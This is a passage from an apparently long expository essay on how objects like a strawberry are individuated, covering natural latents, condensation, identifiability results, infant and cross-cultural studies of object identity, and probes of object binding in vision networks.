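The theorem also tolerates error, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one. The first majority is in serious doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half,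 which covers about 6% of the possibilities. In those cases the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average should be about 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058.

The general bound is the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error. So someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. Treating the two batches separately halves the bound, because the first batch determines its own majority without error.

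The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it or how long it would take to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. If one of the agents is an AI, an engineer also has to find the AI's latent inside its model.

### What lasts from noon to one o'clock

Another of their examples concerns persistence. Some randomly changing systems have a timescale *T* over which their state splits into two components. One almost certainly stays the same for *T* steps, while the other ends up nearly independent of the earlier state. The component that stays the same should then be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states.

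Let *X*₁ be the state of a plate holding a strawberry at noon and *X*₂ its state at one o'clock. The arrangement of the strawberry's cells and a scar on its skin will be much the same at both times, whereas the air molecules' positions at one will carry almost no information about their positions at noon. Any two models that explain how the two states are related must therefore contain enough information to determine the cell arrangement and the scar. In drawing a boundary around a flower, Wentworth used the same kind of lasting structure to decide where an object goes. No boundary is needed here, but the latent covers everything that lasts, including a chip in the plate.

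The timescale affects what the latent tracks. If *X*₂ is the state of the plate a month later, the berry has rotted and the chip may be most of what is left. Someone who wants the latent to track a strawberry has to choose a period that strawberries survive, so choosing *T* requires some knowledge of the kind of thing being tracked.

A value staying the same also does not establish that an object persists. The arrangement of cells is a natural latent between Ruby before a machine scans it and the replica afterwards, and between Ruby and the berry rebuilt from its pulp, so these cases cause the same trouble here as they did for the flower boundary. A natural latent identifies what two observations have in common, but Wiggins, Sidelle and Kripke disagreed about which common features make for *identity*, and the theorem does not resolve that disagreement.

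### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists if and only if one can compute some quantity from either observable alone, and the observables are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of observables have no such quantity. Suppose that in some (invented) crop, color and taste go together like this:

| | Sweet | Sour |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% | 10% |
| Pale | 10% | 40% |

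Since all four combinations occur, nothing that varies can be determined with certainty from the color alone and also from the taste alone. Alice could use color as her latent and Bob could use taste, and both models would predict the crop perfectly. But someone who knows only a berry's taste will guess its color wrong one time in five, so neither latent determines the other. Most interesting natural latents are approximate, and in a case like this even the approximation is poor.

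Redundancy can also be approximated in different ways. In one reader's example, a bathroom mirror fogs over at about the same temperatures that give a person goose pimples. Someone who has checked either the mirror or the person's skin learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the other, but neither reveals the exact temperature. This makes the temperature a *stochastic* natural latent. Whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror is a *deterministic* one, because either the mirror or the skin is nearly enough to determine it.

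The guarantee of translation requires a deterministic natural latent, but a stochastic one is easier to test for in data. It would therefore help to know that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one of its steps turned out to be invalid. A year later, Lorell used language models to produce a new proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

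For two observables, the new theorem states that the errors of the best deterministic latent add up to at most *C* times those of any stochastic one. Lorell's proof gave *C* = 1,771. Others soon reduced this to 96 and showed that *C* cannot be less than about 1.95. If the stochastic errors total a thousandth of a bit, a constant of 1,771 allows the deterministic errors to reach almost 1.8 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no concept contains, while a constant of 96 keeps them below a tenth of a bit.

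Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions, which is a stricter condition than it may seem. De Blanc's two corridors fail it, because crossing one takes three moves and crossing the other takes four. An AI that is much better than people at predicting how strawberries rot fails it too. Wentworth and Lorell weaken the condition by applying it only to the chosen observables, so the agents can disagree about everything else. That should be enough for a berry on a plate, which people already predict well. It seems less likely to be enough for the cellular details in Yudkowsky's task, because an AI able to do the task would know far more about them than its makers do.

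### Dividing up what one observes

The agents must also agree on how to divide their observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂. The division can change the result even for a die. If each roll is a separate observable, the bias is not redundant, since a single roll reveals little about it, but if 1,000 rolls are split into two batches of 500, either batch gives a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large groups like these, partly because their error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

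With strawberries, the division can affect how many things there seem to be. Suppose two berries lie at opposite ends of a plate. Each is red or pale with equal probability, independently of the other, and neither changes color. A camera records both berries at noon and at one o'clock. Let *r* be the color of the left berry and *s* the color of the right.

| *X*₁ | *X*₂ | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
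| Both berries at noon | Both berries at one | The pair (*r*, *s*) |
| The left berry at both times | The right berry at both times | A constant, since the berries are independent |
| The left berry at noon | The left berry at one | *r* |

Only the last row yields a variable for one berry, and someone had to pick out that berry before setting up the division. The division in the first row requires only a clock. It shows that something about the plate lasts, but not that two things do. The pair "color of the left berry, and whether the berries match" contains the same information as (*r*, *s*), so it is an equally good natural latent, and the theorem does not favor the version with one variable per berry.

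The choice of observables also affects whether one gets an individual or a kind. Two views of one berry share facts about that berry, while a berry from Kent and one from Spain share facts about strawberries. So some of the individuation happens when the observations are divided, before the theorem applies. Dividing them by time or by camera assumes much less than dividing them by berry.

### Filing information where it is needed

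Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, can separate the two berries. It organizes a whole description into parts, rather than looking for one variable that all the observations share. It then scores the organized description by how easily one can use it to answer questions.

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with any of those tags. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If two answers both rely on differential equations, the equations should go in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk has to fetch them twice for a visitor who asks both questions. But if a notebook has too many tags, the clerk fetches text that the visitor doesn't need.

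In the mathematical version, the answers are *given* variables *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₙ, and a notebook is a latent variable Λ_B whose tags form the set *B*. The latents tagged with a given variable must together determine it. For a set *A* of questions, the cost is

score(*A*) = Σ *H*(Λ_B | latents whose tags include all of *B* and more), summed over every *B* that overlaps *A*

where *H* is the number of bits of uncertainty. The cost can't be lower than *H*(*Y*_A), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

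Take the camera's four readings as the given variables. Here are three ways to file the same two bits:

| What the notebooks contain | Left berry at noon | Right berry at noon | Both at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colors in one notebook, tagged with all four readings | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The left color, tagged with all four, and whether the berries match, tagged with the right berry's two | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
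| The left color, tagged with the left berry's two, and the right color, tagged with the right berry's two | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Lowest possible cost | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Only the third filing reaches the minimum. It has one notebook per berry, and nobody had to label which berry each reading belonged to.

Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* applies to any two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set *A* of those variables, the latents tagged with at least everything in *A* in one condensation determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. So two people who condense the camera's readings perfectly must both isolate the color of the left berry. If their condensations are only nearly perfect, information can end up in latents with slightly different tags, and the theorem matches somewhat larger groups of latents instead.

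Natural latents are close to a special case of condensation. A natural latent corresponds to a condensation with one notebook tagged with every observable and one private notebook for each observable. Conversely, a good condensation yields a natural latent for any group of observables whose smaller subsets share no further structure. Condensation differs from compression, which minimizes total length and may leave the result unreadable. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), a follow-up by Demski, calls condensation's advantage "local relevance", meaning that one can answer a typical question by retrieving a small part of the information.

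Perfect condensation is not always possible. Suppose the three questions are whether the left berry is red, whether the right berry is red, and whether the two match. Any two of the answers are independent, but together they determine the third. If each answer has its own notebook, a visitor who asks all three questions reads three bits to get two bits of information. If the notebooks contain only the two colors, a visitor who asks only whether the berries match has to read two bits instead of one. The notebooks could instead record the left berry's color and whether the berries match, and the visitor could work out the right berry's color from those. Nothing in the data favors any of these arrangements, so two careful agents could choose different ones.

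Like natural latents, condensation depends on the variables it starts from. If an instrument twice reports the left berry's color and twice reports whether the berries match, the perfect condensation of these readings has a notebook for the match but none for the right berry. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" partly because splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Eisenstat sees his aims as intersubjective, and thinks Wentworth's theory comes too close to assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Demski notes that Eisenstat's mathematics does not reflect this difference, because it too gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents.

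Work in 2026 has tried to extend the theorem to less tidy cases. A looser standard, "almost perfect condensation", gives a one-to-one match between two agents' latents only if the sets of tags are far enough apart. Otherwise it guarantees only that a few latents in one system determine each latent in the other. A strawberry with its cap and the same strawberry without it bear on nearly the same observations, so this weaker result is probably the most one could expect for the cap. Demski has more basic doubts about the theory as a model of thinking. The theory counts the effort of fetching information but not of computing with it, and it assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch everything with a matching tag.

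### Recovering the variables behind the data

These theorems compare finished models and don't guarantee that training will produce one with the right latents. Statisticians call this the problem of *identifiability*. A method identifies the variables behind some data if every solution it accepts recovers them, apart from known ambiguities such as relabeling.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a result of this sort for LeJEPA, a way of training a network without labels. The network sees pairs of related inputs, such as two frames of a video, and learns to represent both inputs in a pair similarly. Its representations, taken together, must also follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, which stops the network from representing every input alike.

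In the idealized world of the proof, the true state *z* has *N* independent, bell-shaped coordinates, such as the positions of objects. An unknown process turns *z* into what the camera records. From one frame to the next, the state changes to

*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much carries over. Write *h*(*z*) for the network's representation of a scene whose true state is *z*. If training succeeds completely, then *h*(*z*) = *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection.

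The reason is that distortions are harder to predict from frame to frame. If ρ is 0.9, a coordinate of *z* has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, a purely quadratic feature has ρ² = 0.81, and a purely cubic one has ρ³ ≈ 0.73. So any curvature in the representation makes the two members of a pair less alike than they could be. Two networks trained perfectly on the same world would therefore differ only by a rotation, which multiplying by a single matrix could undo. Klindt and colleagues also show that the result still holds approximately if training falls slightly short.

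This theorem uses pairs of related views but, unlike Wentworth and Lorell's, does not require dividing the observations into parts. However, it makes strong assumptions about the world. The paper proves that, among worlds with independent coordinates and additive noise, the guarantee holds only when the coordinates have bell-shaped distributions. Whether there is a strawberry on the plate is a yes-or-no variable, so its distribution is not bell-shaped.

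The remaining rotation matters a great deal for individual objects. In an example from *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026), a household robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife next to it. If the two positions are rotated by 45 degrees, the network's variables become, up to scale, their sum and their difference. The network has lost no information, but changing either variable now moves both the cup and the knife. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the rotated variables is as good as planning with the true ones, but only for goals that rotation doesn't affect, which excludes goals about the cup alone.

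Zheng and colleagues show how to remove the rotation. Each true variable affects some set of the observed quantities. Rotating two variables into each other generally produces new variables that each affect every quantity that either original affected. So if no two true variables affect the same set, and no effects happen to cancel out, the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the true variables, up to their order and sign.

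Like condensation, this method relies on how the observations are divided to separate objects. If every sensor responded to both the cup and the knife, the two would have the same footprint and the method could not tell them apart. Raw pixels can have this problem, because a footprint contains every pixel that a variable ever affects, so two objects that can each appear anywhere in the picture have the same footprint. The proof also assumes that the variables are independent. The cap and the flesh of a strawberry move together while attached, so their positions are not independent, and the theorem does not settle whether the cap belongs to the fruit.

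A less encouraging result concerns one of the simplest models with latent variables, the factor model that psychologists have used since the early twentieth century to study general intelligence. It explains many measurements *x* by a few hidden factors ξ:

*x* = Λξ + ε

Here Λ is a table of weights (not a latent, as it was above) and ε is noise. Peeters (2026) shows in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* that even if we know the number of factors and every weight, and have fixed the rotation, infinitely many different factors still fit. The measurements determine only part of each factor, and we can fill in the rest with arbitrary noise of the right size and still meet every requirement of the model.

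The rivals can be very different. If ρ now stands for the correlation between a factor and the best estimate of it from the measurements, the two most dissimilar rivals have a correlation of

γ = 2ρ² − 1

At ρ = 0.71, which many researchers would consider a strong correlation, γ is about zero. Two people could then agree on every measurement and every weight but mean unrelated things by "ripeness".

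The disagreement shrinks as the number of measurements grows. Suppose a single factor, ripeness, accounts for half the variance of each of *p* measurements, such as color, softness and smell, and the other half is independent noise. Then ρ² = *p*/(*p* + 1), so γ = (*p* − 1)/(*p* + 1). The most dissimilar rivals have a correlation of 0.5 with three measurements, 0.8 with nine, and 0.98 with 99. Peeters proves in general that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of measurements goes to infinity, provided the new measurements also fit the model.

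More measurements help because they add redundancy. With 99 of them, either half of the list would give nearly the same estimate of ripeness, so ripeness is close to being a natural latent. Three measurements are too few to split this way. Adding more pixels to a single photograph may not help much, because unusual lighting affects neighboring pixels together and their errors are therefore not independent.

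## How people individuate and track objects

The theorems about shared concepts compare two agents. An engineer who applies them to an AI treats one of the agents as representing people in general, which is reasonable only if people divide up the world in much the same way. People do agree about a great deal, since strangers can buy and sell strawberries without first discussing what counts as a strawberry. Psychologists have studied infants and toddlers to find the sources of this agreement, and cases that adults rarely encounter to find its limits.

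### What infants expect of any object

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, considers infants especially good subjects for studying how people divide a scene into objects, because infants recognize few kinds of thing. She describes the process with four principles. The first, *cohesion*, is that two points on visible surfaces lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them. The second, *boundedness*, is that two such points lie on different objects only if no such path links them. Together, these imply that two points lie on the same object if and only if a path links them. The other two principles are that, whenever the scene allows it, people see objects as moving rigidly and separated objects as moving independently. Spelke (1994) also states a principle of *continuity*, that a moving object traces exactly one connected path through space and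 time.

None of these principles refers to a kind of thing. Someone using them would group the strawberry's cap with its flesh, because a connected surface joins them, and could follow the berry across a kitchen, as Michael Ayers thought people could. But the principles wouldn't help them follow the berry through being crushed, or keep track of sand. Rips and Hespos (2015) report that infants lose track of how many piles of sand there are in situations where they can keep track of solid objects. This fits the pattern view, since a pile keeps neither its boundary nor its internal arrangement when it moves.

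### Two toys and one screen

In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) tested whether infants also use more specific sortals, such as "ball", to count objects. They measured looking time, assuming that infants look longer at what they don't expect. In one experiment, twelve 10-month-olds saw a toy come out to the left of one screen and go back, and then an identical toy do the same to the right of another screen. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked for an average of 9.3 seconds if there was one toy and 7.5 seconds if there were two. They seem to have expected two, because one toy could not have been in both places without crossing the gap.

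The main experiments used a single wide screen and two different objects. For example, a bottle came out on the left and went back, then a ball came out on the right and went back, and so on. An adult would conclude that at least two things were behind the screen. Xu and Carey compared 16 infants of 10 months with 16 of 12 months. Since infants generally prefer looking at two different toys, they also measured this preference beforehand, in trials where nothing emerged from behind the screen:

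| Age and condition | Looking at one object | Looking at two objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months, beforehand | 6.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| 10 months, after the objects emerged in turn | 6.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| 12 months, beforehand | 8.1 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| 12 months, after the objects emerged in turn | 8.7 seconds | 7.7 seconds |

The younger infants kept their preference for two objects, as if seeing a bottle and a ball gave them no reason to expect two things, but the older infants lost it. The younger ones had probably noticed the difference between the objects, since in another experiment infants of that age grew bored when a duck kept appearing but not when a duck and a ball alternated. They did better if the experimenter briefly showed them both toys at once. Only 5 of the 16 infants given this help looked longer at two objects, compared with 15 of the 16 without it.

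Xu and Carey suggest that infants begin with one sortal, *object*, and track objects by their location and movement. Infants acquire more specific sortals around their first birthday. Wiggins would disagree with part of this, because he thought "body" was too generic to pick anything out. The timing suggests that language plays a role. According to their parents, 11 of 13 twelve-month-olds understood the words for at least two of the four objects, while 13 of 23 ten-month-olds understood at most one. Xu later found that even 9-month-olds succeeded if an experimenter named each toy as it appeared ("a duck", "a ball"). But Xu and Carey acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether the 12-month-olds relied on kinds or just on properties such as shape.

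### Other explanations of the infants' failure

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, examined a different interpretation: infants register both objects but have trouble using this information once the screen is gone. This interpretation is supported by the finding that infants under 10 months do better when the task is simpler. For example, if a block goes behind a screen and a ball comes out and stays in view, they are surprised when the screen drops and there is no block.

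*Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) reviews a finding in which 12-month-olds watched two cups that differed only in pattern emerge in turn from behind a screen. The infants were not surprised when the screen dropped to reveal one cup, or even no cup. If the same cup had appeared on both sides, an empty stage did surprise them. So the infants who fail to individuate the two cups seem to have no expectation about what is behind the screen, and have not concluded that there is only one object.

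Lin and colleagues explain this with two mental systems. The first keeps a temporary file for each object, but it opens a second file only if it can distinguish the objects by category or by a broad difference in location, such as behind the screen or beside it. The second reasons about physical events and can also use features such as color. If the two systems produce different counts of the objects when an event ends, the infant stores nothing that could guide expectations about the next event.

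On this account, any difference in category, even a temporary one, should help. Lin and colleagues tested 96 infants aged 14 months with two cylinders that differed only in color and pattern. After seeing one cylinder rest on a base and the other hold the base up, the infants succeeded at the screen task. In another experiment with 96 infants, 9-month-olds succeeded after seeing arrays of similarly shaped objects, such as several blocks.

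A cylinder doesn't stop existing when its function changes, so "thing that held up a base" is not the kind of sortal Wiggins needs. Categories without persistence conditions can apparently still help infants count, so their success at 12 months is weak evidence that people trace each object under one lasting kind. Wiggins's claim about the objects themselves could still be true.

Other evidence fits the sortal view better. When 14-month-olds saw a toy rabbit go into a box and a carrot come out, they expected another object to still be in the box. Infants who had already seen a simple mechanism turn a stuffed animal into a different object did not. The changes they thought an object could survive depended on what they had learned about similar objects.

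Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, doubt that infants individuate objects at all. They point out that every visible difference in number is also a difference in appearance. A scene with two screens has more edges than a scene with one. An infant could learn which patterns usually follow which without representing any object as the same one seen before. Hildebrandt and colleagues calculate that the physical-reasoning system correctly predicts infants' expectations in five of six types of task without object files. In the sixth, neither the physical-reasoning system nor the object-file system predicts them correctly.

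This proposal is hard to refute with looking times, for much the same reason that Quine's linguist could not rule out rabbit stages. It is also very flexible. It explains an infant's failure by supposing that the infant has not yet learned how certain features change, and that supposition needs independent evidence. But the proposal shows that behavior that looks like counting objects may not require the concept of an object.

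### Words for objects and words for stuff

Quine conjectured that children learn the difference between objects and substances from grammar, by mastering expressions such as "a cup" and "some water". *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1991) tested this on children who had barely begun to use such grammar. An experimenter showed each child an unfamiliar object, such as a copper plumbing fitting, and said, "This is my blicket." The child then had to choose whether a plastic fitting of the same shape or some pieces of copper was the blicket. In other trials, the experimenter named a substance, such as hair gel in a single pile, and the child chose between several small piles of the same gel and a single pile of a different substance.

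If children simply attend to whatever stands out, the complicated shape of a plumbing fitting might explain why they choose by shape. So a further experiment gave the objects simple shapes, such as pyramids and kidneys, and arranged most of the substances in elaborate ones. Soja and colleagues tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 children of about two and a half. Chance would be 50%:

| Age | Chose the match in shape and number: objects | Chose the match in shape and number: substances |
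|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 89% | 32% |
| 2½ years | 91% | 16% |

In both experiments, two-year-olds' ability to distinguish objects from substances had almost no correlation with their command of the grammar (0.06 and 0.04). This counts against conventionalists who think language creates the distinction, but not against Hirsch or Thomasson, whose claims are about what words mean rather than how infants see the world. Learning words may still contribute to the distinction. Other researchers found that children between 17 and 33 months don't systematically extend the name of a solid thing to others of the same shape until they know many nouns.

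Japanese grammar does not mark the difference between "a cup" and "some water". Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, compared how English and Japanese speakers extend a new word to other things. For complex objects, whose shapes suggest a function, both groups extended the word to things of the same shape. For simple objects, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax, English speakers still tended to go by shape, but Japanese speakers did so much less. Japanese speakers thus treated the lump more as a substance ("some blicket") than English speakers did, who treated it more as an object ("a blicket").

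Based on further experiments, Imai and Mazuka (2007) argue that everyone distinguishes individuals from stuff, but that language affects how people apply the distinction. Research on adults also suggests that language has an effect. John Lucy found that Yucatec-speaking Maya classify objects by material, whereas English speakers classify them by shape.

English and Japanese speakers should both treat a strawberry as an individual object, since it has a distinctive shape and internal structure. They might differ on a smooth lump of strawberry jelly. An AI that learned from English speakers could count lumps of jelly where a Japanese speaker would measure an amount.

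### The ship of Theseus

How people weigh form against matter also affects whether they think something is the same object as before. Plutarch describes a ship that the Athenians preserved by replacing its planks as they decayed. Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone kept the old planks and put them back together in their original order. Call the original ship *a*, the repaired ship *b* and the reassembled ship *c*. Repairing a ship seems to preserve it, so *a* = *b*. Taking a ship apart and putting it back together also seems to preserve it, so *a* = *c*. But then *b* = *c*, which is impossible because there are now two ships.

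In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave a version of the story to 2,722 people in 22 countries. In their version, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. Last month he built a second boat from the old planks, following the old plans. Two friends want to borrow Drifter and disagree about which boat it is. Of the 2,426 people left after excluding those who misunderstood the story, 64% chose the repaired boat as Drifter.

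Answers varied widely across groups. In Italy, 82% chose the repaired boat, while 71% of the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, chose the boat made of the original planks. Answers in Spain, the United Kingdom, Mongolia and Indonesia did not differ significantly from an even split. Average certainty was about 79% for both answers. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking agreed less. Of those who got every question right, 58% chose the repaired boat, compared with 76% of those who got every question wrong.

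Researchers disagree about how much such variation matters. Joshua Knobe considers philosophical intuitions surprisingly robust across demographic groups, even in studies that find statistically significant differences. Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call his account seriously mistaken. The rowboat results give some support to both sides, since most groups leaned the same way but the Nasa differed. For a designer, the Nasa result matters more than the average, because an AI that returned the repaired boat to everyone would be wrong by the standards of most people in that group.

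In *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*, Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues object that these answers show that people disagree with each other, not that any one person is conflicted. To address this, five follow-up studies with British and American participants added the options "both" and "neither". In each study, between 44% and 71% of participants chose "both" and at most 7% chose "neither". Many who chose "both" could explain how each boat was Drifter in a different sense.

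Participants then had to pick the better candidate, and their choice depended on the story. When the friends wanted Drifter for an outing, 66% picked the repaired boat, compared with half when the friends wanted it for a museum exhibition. In a shorter story about a ship called Theseus, 68% picked the ship built from the old parts.

### The closest continuer

Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman proposed a general account of such judgments in 2006, the *causal-continuer model*, which they based on a theory by the philosopher Robert Nozick. It has two steps. People first consider which later objects are close enough to the original, in terms of how the original caused them to be as they are. If several qualify, people choose the closest. Writing *c*(*x*, *y*) for the closeness of a later object *y* to an original *x*, and θ for the minimum required, people judge that *y* is *x* if

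*c*(*x*, *y*) ≥ θ, and *c*(*x*, *y*) > *c*(*x*, *z*) for every rival *z*

In experiments by Rips and colleagues, a numerical version of the model accurately predicted which of two objects people would identify with an original.

The model can accommodate disagreement about Drifter. Suppose, for simplicity, that closeness is a weighted average of continuity of form, with weight *w*, and continuity of matter, with weight 1 − *w*. The repaired boat has full continuity of form and none of matter, so it scores *w*. The boat reassembled from the old planks has the reverse, so it scores 1 − *w*. People who give form more than half the weight choose the repaired boat, and those who give it less than half choose the reassembled one.

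The model also applies to Ruby, the strawberry from the earlier cases. The rebuilt berry is Ruby if it is close enough to the original, because there is no other candidate. A replica lying next to Ruby is not Ruby, because she is the better candidate, but if someone destroyed her, the replica might then count as Ruby. Wiggins would not let the answer depend on whether another candidate exists, so if the model describes people correctly, an AI that followed his theory strictly would sometimes disagree with its users.

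Judging by the closest continuer can even lead to contradictions. Take someone with *w* = 0.4 and θ = 0.3:

1. Last year, before John used the old planks, the repaired boat had no rival and scored about 0.4. So it was Drifter.
2. Today's repaired boat is almost exactly like last year's in both form and matter. So it is the same boat as last year's.
3. Of today's two boats, the one made of the old planks is closer to the original, by 0.6 to 0.4. So that one is Drifter, and the repaired boat is not.

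Lines 1 and 2 imply that today's repaired boat is Drifter, which contradicts line 3. An AI with these standards would hand over one boat if it followed Drifter year by year, and the other if it compared only the first day with the last. People seem to make such judgments about icebergs, tigers and hamsters, and some researchers have concluded that the ordinary concept of identity is not transitive. A less drastic explanation is that people switch between senses of "the same", as the popularity of the answer "both" suggests.

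### Whose answer an AI should learn

The evidence that people share a scheme for individuating objects is strongest for solid things that hold together, move on connected paths and have a distinctive shape. A strawberry carried across a kitchen meets all of these conditions, and none of the experiments gives reason to expect people to disagree about it. For such cases the human target looks determinate enough, whichever theory explains why. Some of the infant evidence supports the sortal view and some supports the pattern view, but the two views rarely differ about fruit that has not been crushed or copied.

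The remedy for the rebuilt berry depends on why people disagree. If each person has a settled standard and the standards differ, the question about Ruby has a definite answer for each owner, and the AI needs to know whose berry it is. But if the owner is one of the many people who would say "both", there is no settled answer to discover. Forcing a choice would produce an answer, as it did for Drifter, but that answer might change with the wording of the question. An engineer who trained an AI on such forced choices would teach it the effects of the questionnaire along with the concept. Asking what the owner wants Ruby for would be more useful, since people chose differently for an outing and for a museum.

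## What trained networks represent as objects

After an owner decides what "Ruby" refers to, an engineer still has to find something in the AI to link the name to. Researchers can look for it directly by recording a network's activity while it processes a photograph or a sentence. Much of this work uses networks trained on images and video, in which people can mark the objects and check the network against the marks.

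### Which patches belong together

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Every layer of the network updates these numbers using information from the other patches. Nothing in this design requires the network to keep track of which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether networks learn to do so anyway. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers without changing the network. For two patches represented by *x* and *y*, their most successful probe computes a score of the form

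*s*(*x*, *y*) = *x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*

where a high score means "same object". The probe learns the weights *W* and the constant *b* from photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

On DINOv2-Large, a network trained without labels, the probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%, since most pairs of patches come from different objects. Accuracy was 82.9% for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, but only 76.3% for MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of images. MAE's low score suggests that a network trained to predict missing parts of its input may not represent objects, at least in a form that a simple probe can read.

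DINOv2 also seems to use the grouping. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the representation that the probe relies on, the network got worse at its training task. A system for outlining individual objects dropped from 35.1 to 28.2 on a 100-point scale when it was retrained on the altered representations. They do not claim a causal link between binding and performance.

In a picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the network's middle layers increasingly distinguished one car from another, while later layers grouped the cars together. An engineer looking for one object among many similar ones would therefore do better to look in the middle of such a network than at its output.

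The grouping has a limited range. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of a "same object" verdict depends on the distance *d* between two patches of one object, and found that it roughly follows

*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

For DINOv3, a later network, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43 on one standard set of photographs. The first term becomes negligible at long distances, so the probe's output for opposite ends of a large object depends mostly on *c*. On another set of photographs, the probe correctly identified 97.5% of same-object pairs for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest.

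The constant *c* seems to reflect what kind of thing the patches show. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and 27.8 points worse for small objects in the first set of photographs. A punnet of strawberries is a hard case because it holds many small objects of one class side by side. Simple similarity between patches accounts for less than half of the 12-to-13-point gap, so the probe is responding to more than how alike the strawberries look.

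Singal also found that the probe groups a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as readily as it groups two patches within the whole. This suggests it would group a strawberry's cap with its flesh. But the probe learned what counts as one object from outlines that people drew. If those people had left the caps out of their outlines, a probe trained on the same network might have separated cap from flesh just as reliably. The network would then contain enough information for either boundary, and the labels would determine which one the probe found.

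### Separating objects and choosing one

Another line of research, *object-centric learning*, tries to build networks that represent a scene as separate objects from the start. A common design gives the network a fixed number of *slots*, each a list of numbers, which compete to represent different regions of the image. An engineer could locate the network's representation of the strawberry if one slot reliably held it.

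Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that ordinary segmentation software has largely achieved the aim of separating objects. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot model they compared scored 29.9 out of 100 for how closely its regions matched the true ones, while a segmentation model that had not trained on such scenes scored 63.8. But the segmentation model had learned from about 151,000 images with marked objects, so its score does not show that a network would find the same objects without human guidance.

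Their experiments also show that separating objects does not determine which one is relevant. They used the segmentation model to cut objects out of photographs with misleading backgrounds, then had CLIP classify one cut-out from each photograph. CLIP classified 91.9% of the whole photographs correctly. Accuracy rose to 95.2% when they chose the cut-out to which CLIP gave the highest probability of being in the correct class, but this method requires knowing the answer. When they chose without the answer, accuracy was 88.6%, lower than on the whole photographs. The linking problem also requires both finding good candidates and picking the right one.

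The list of objects depends on how finely one divides a scene. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) built two slot models, each with one level for objects and another for their parts. One model found objects and then divided them, while the other found parts and then grouped them. The researchers compared the results with object parts that people had marked in photographs. The models found 2.2% and 1.7% of these parts, where a part counted as found if a slot's region overlapped it by at least half. When a model found both a part and its whole, it nearly always connected them correctly, but it found both for fewer than 1% of the marked parts.

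Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues explain that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many smaller surfaces. Their models learn by reconstructing the features of an image, which doesn't favor any one of these divisions. Nor does it determine whether a strawberry and its cap are one object or two. Slots also weren't necessary for good performance. A language model answered 49.3% of questions about images correctly when given features that weren't grouped into objects, compared with 48.6% for the best slot model. A useful network may therefore have no single component that represents the strawberry.

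### Losing sight of the ball

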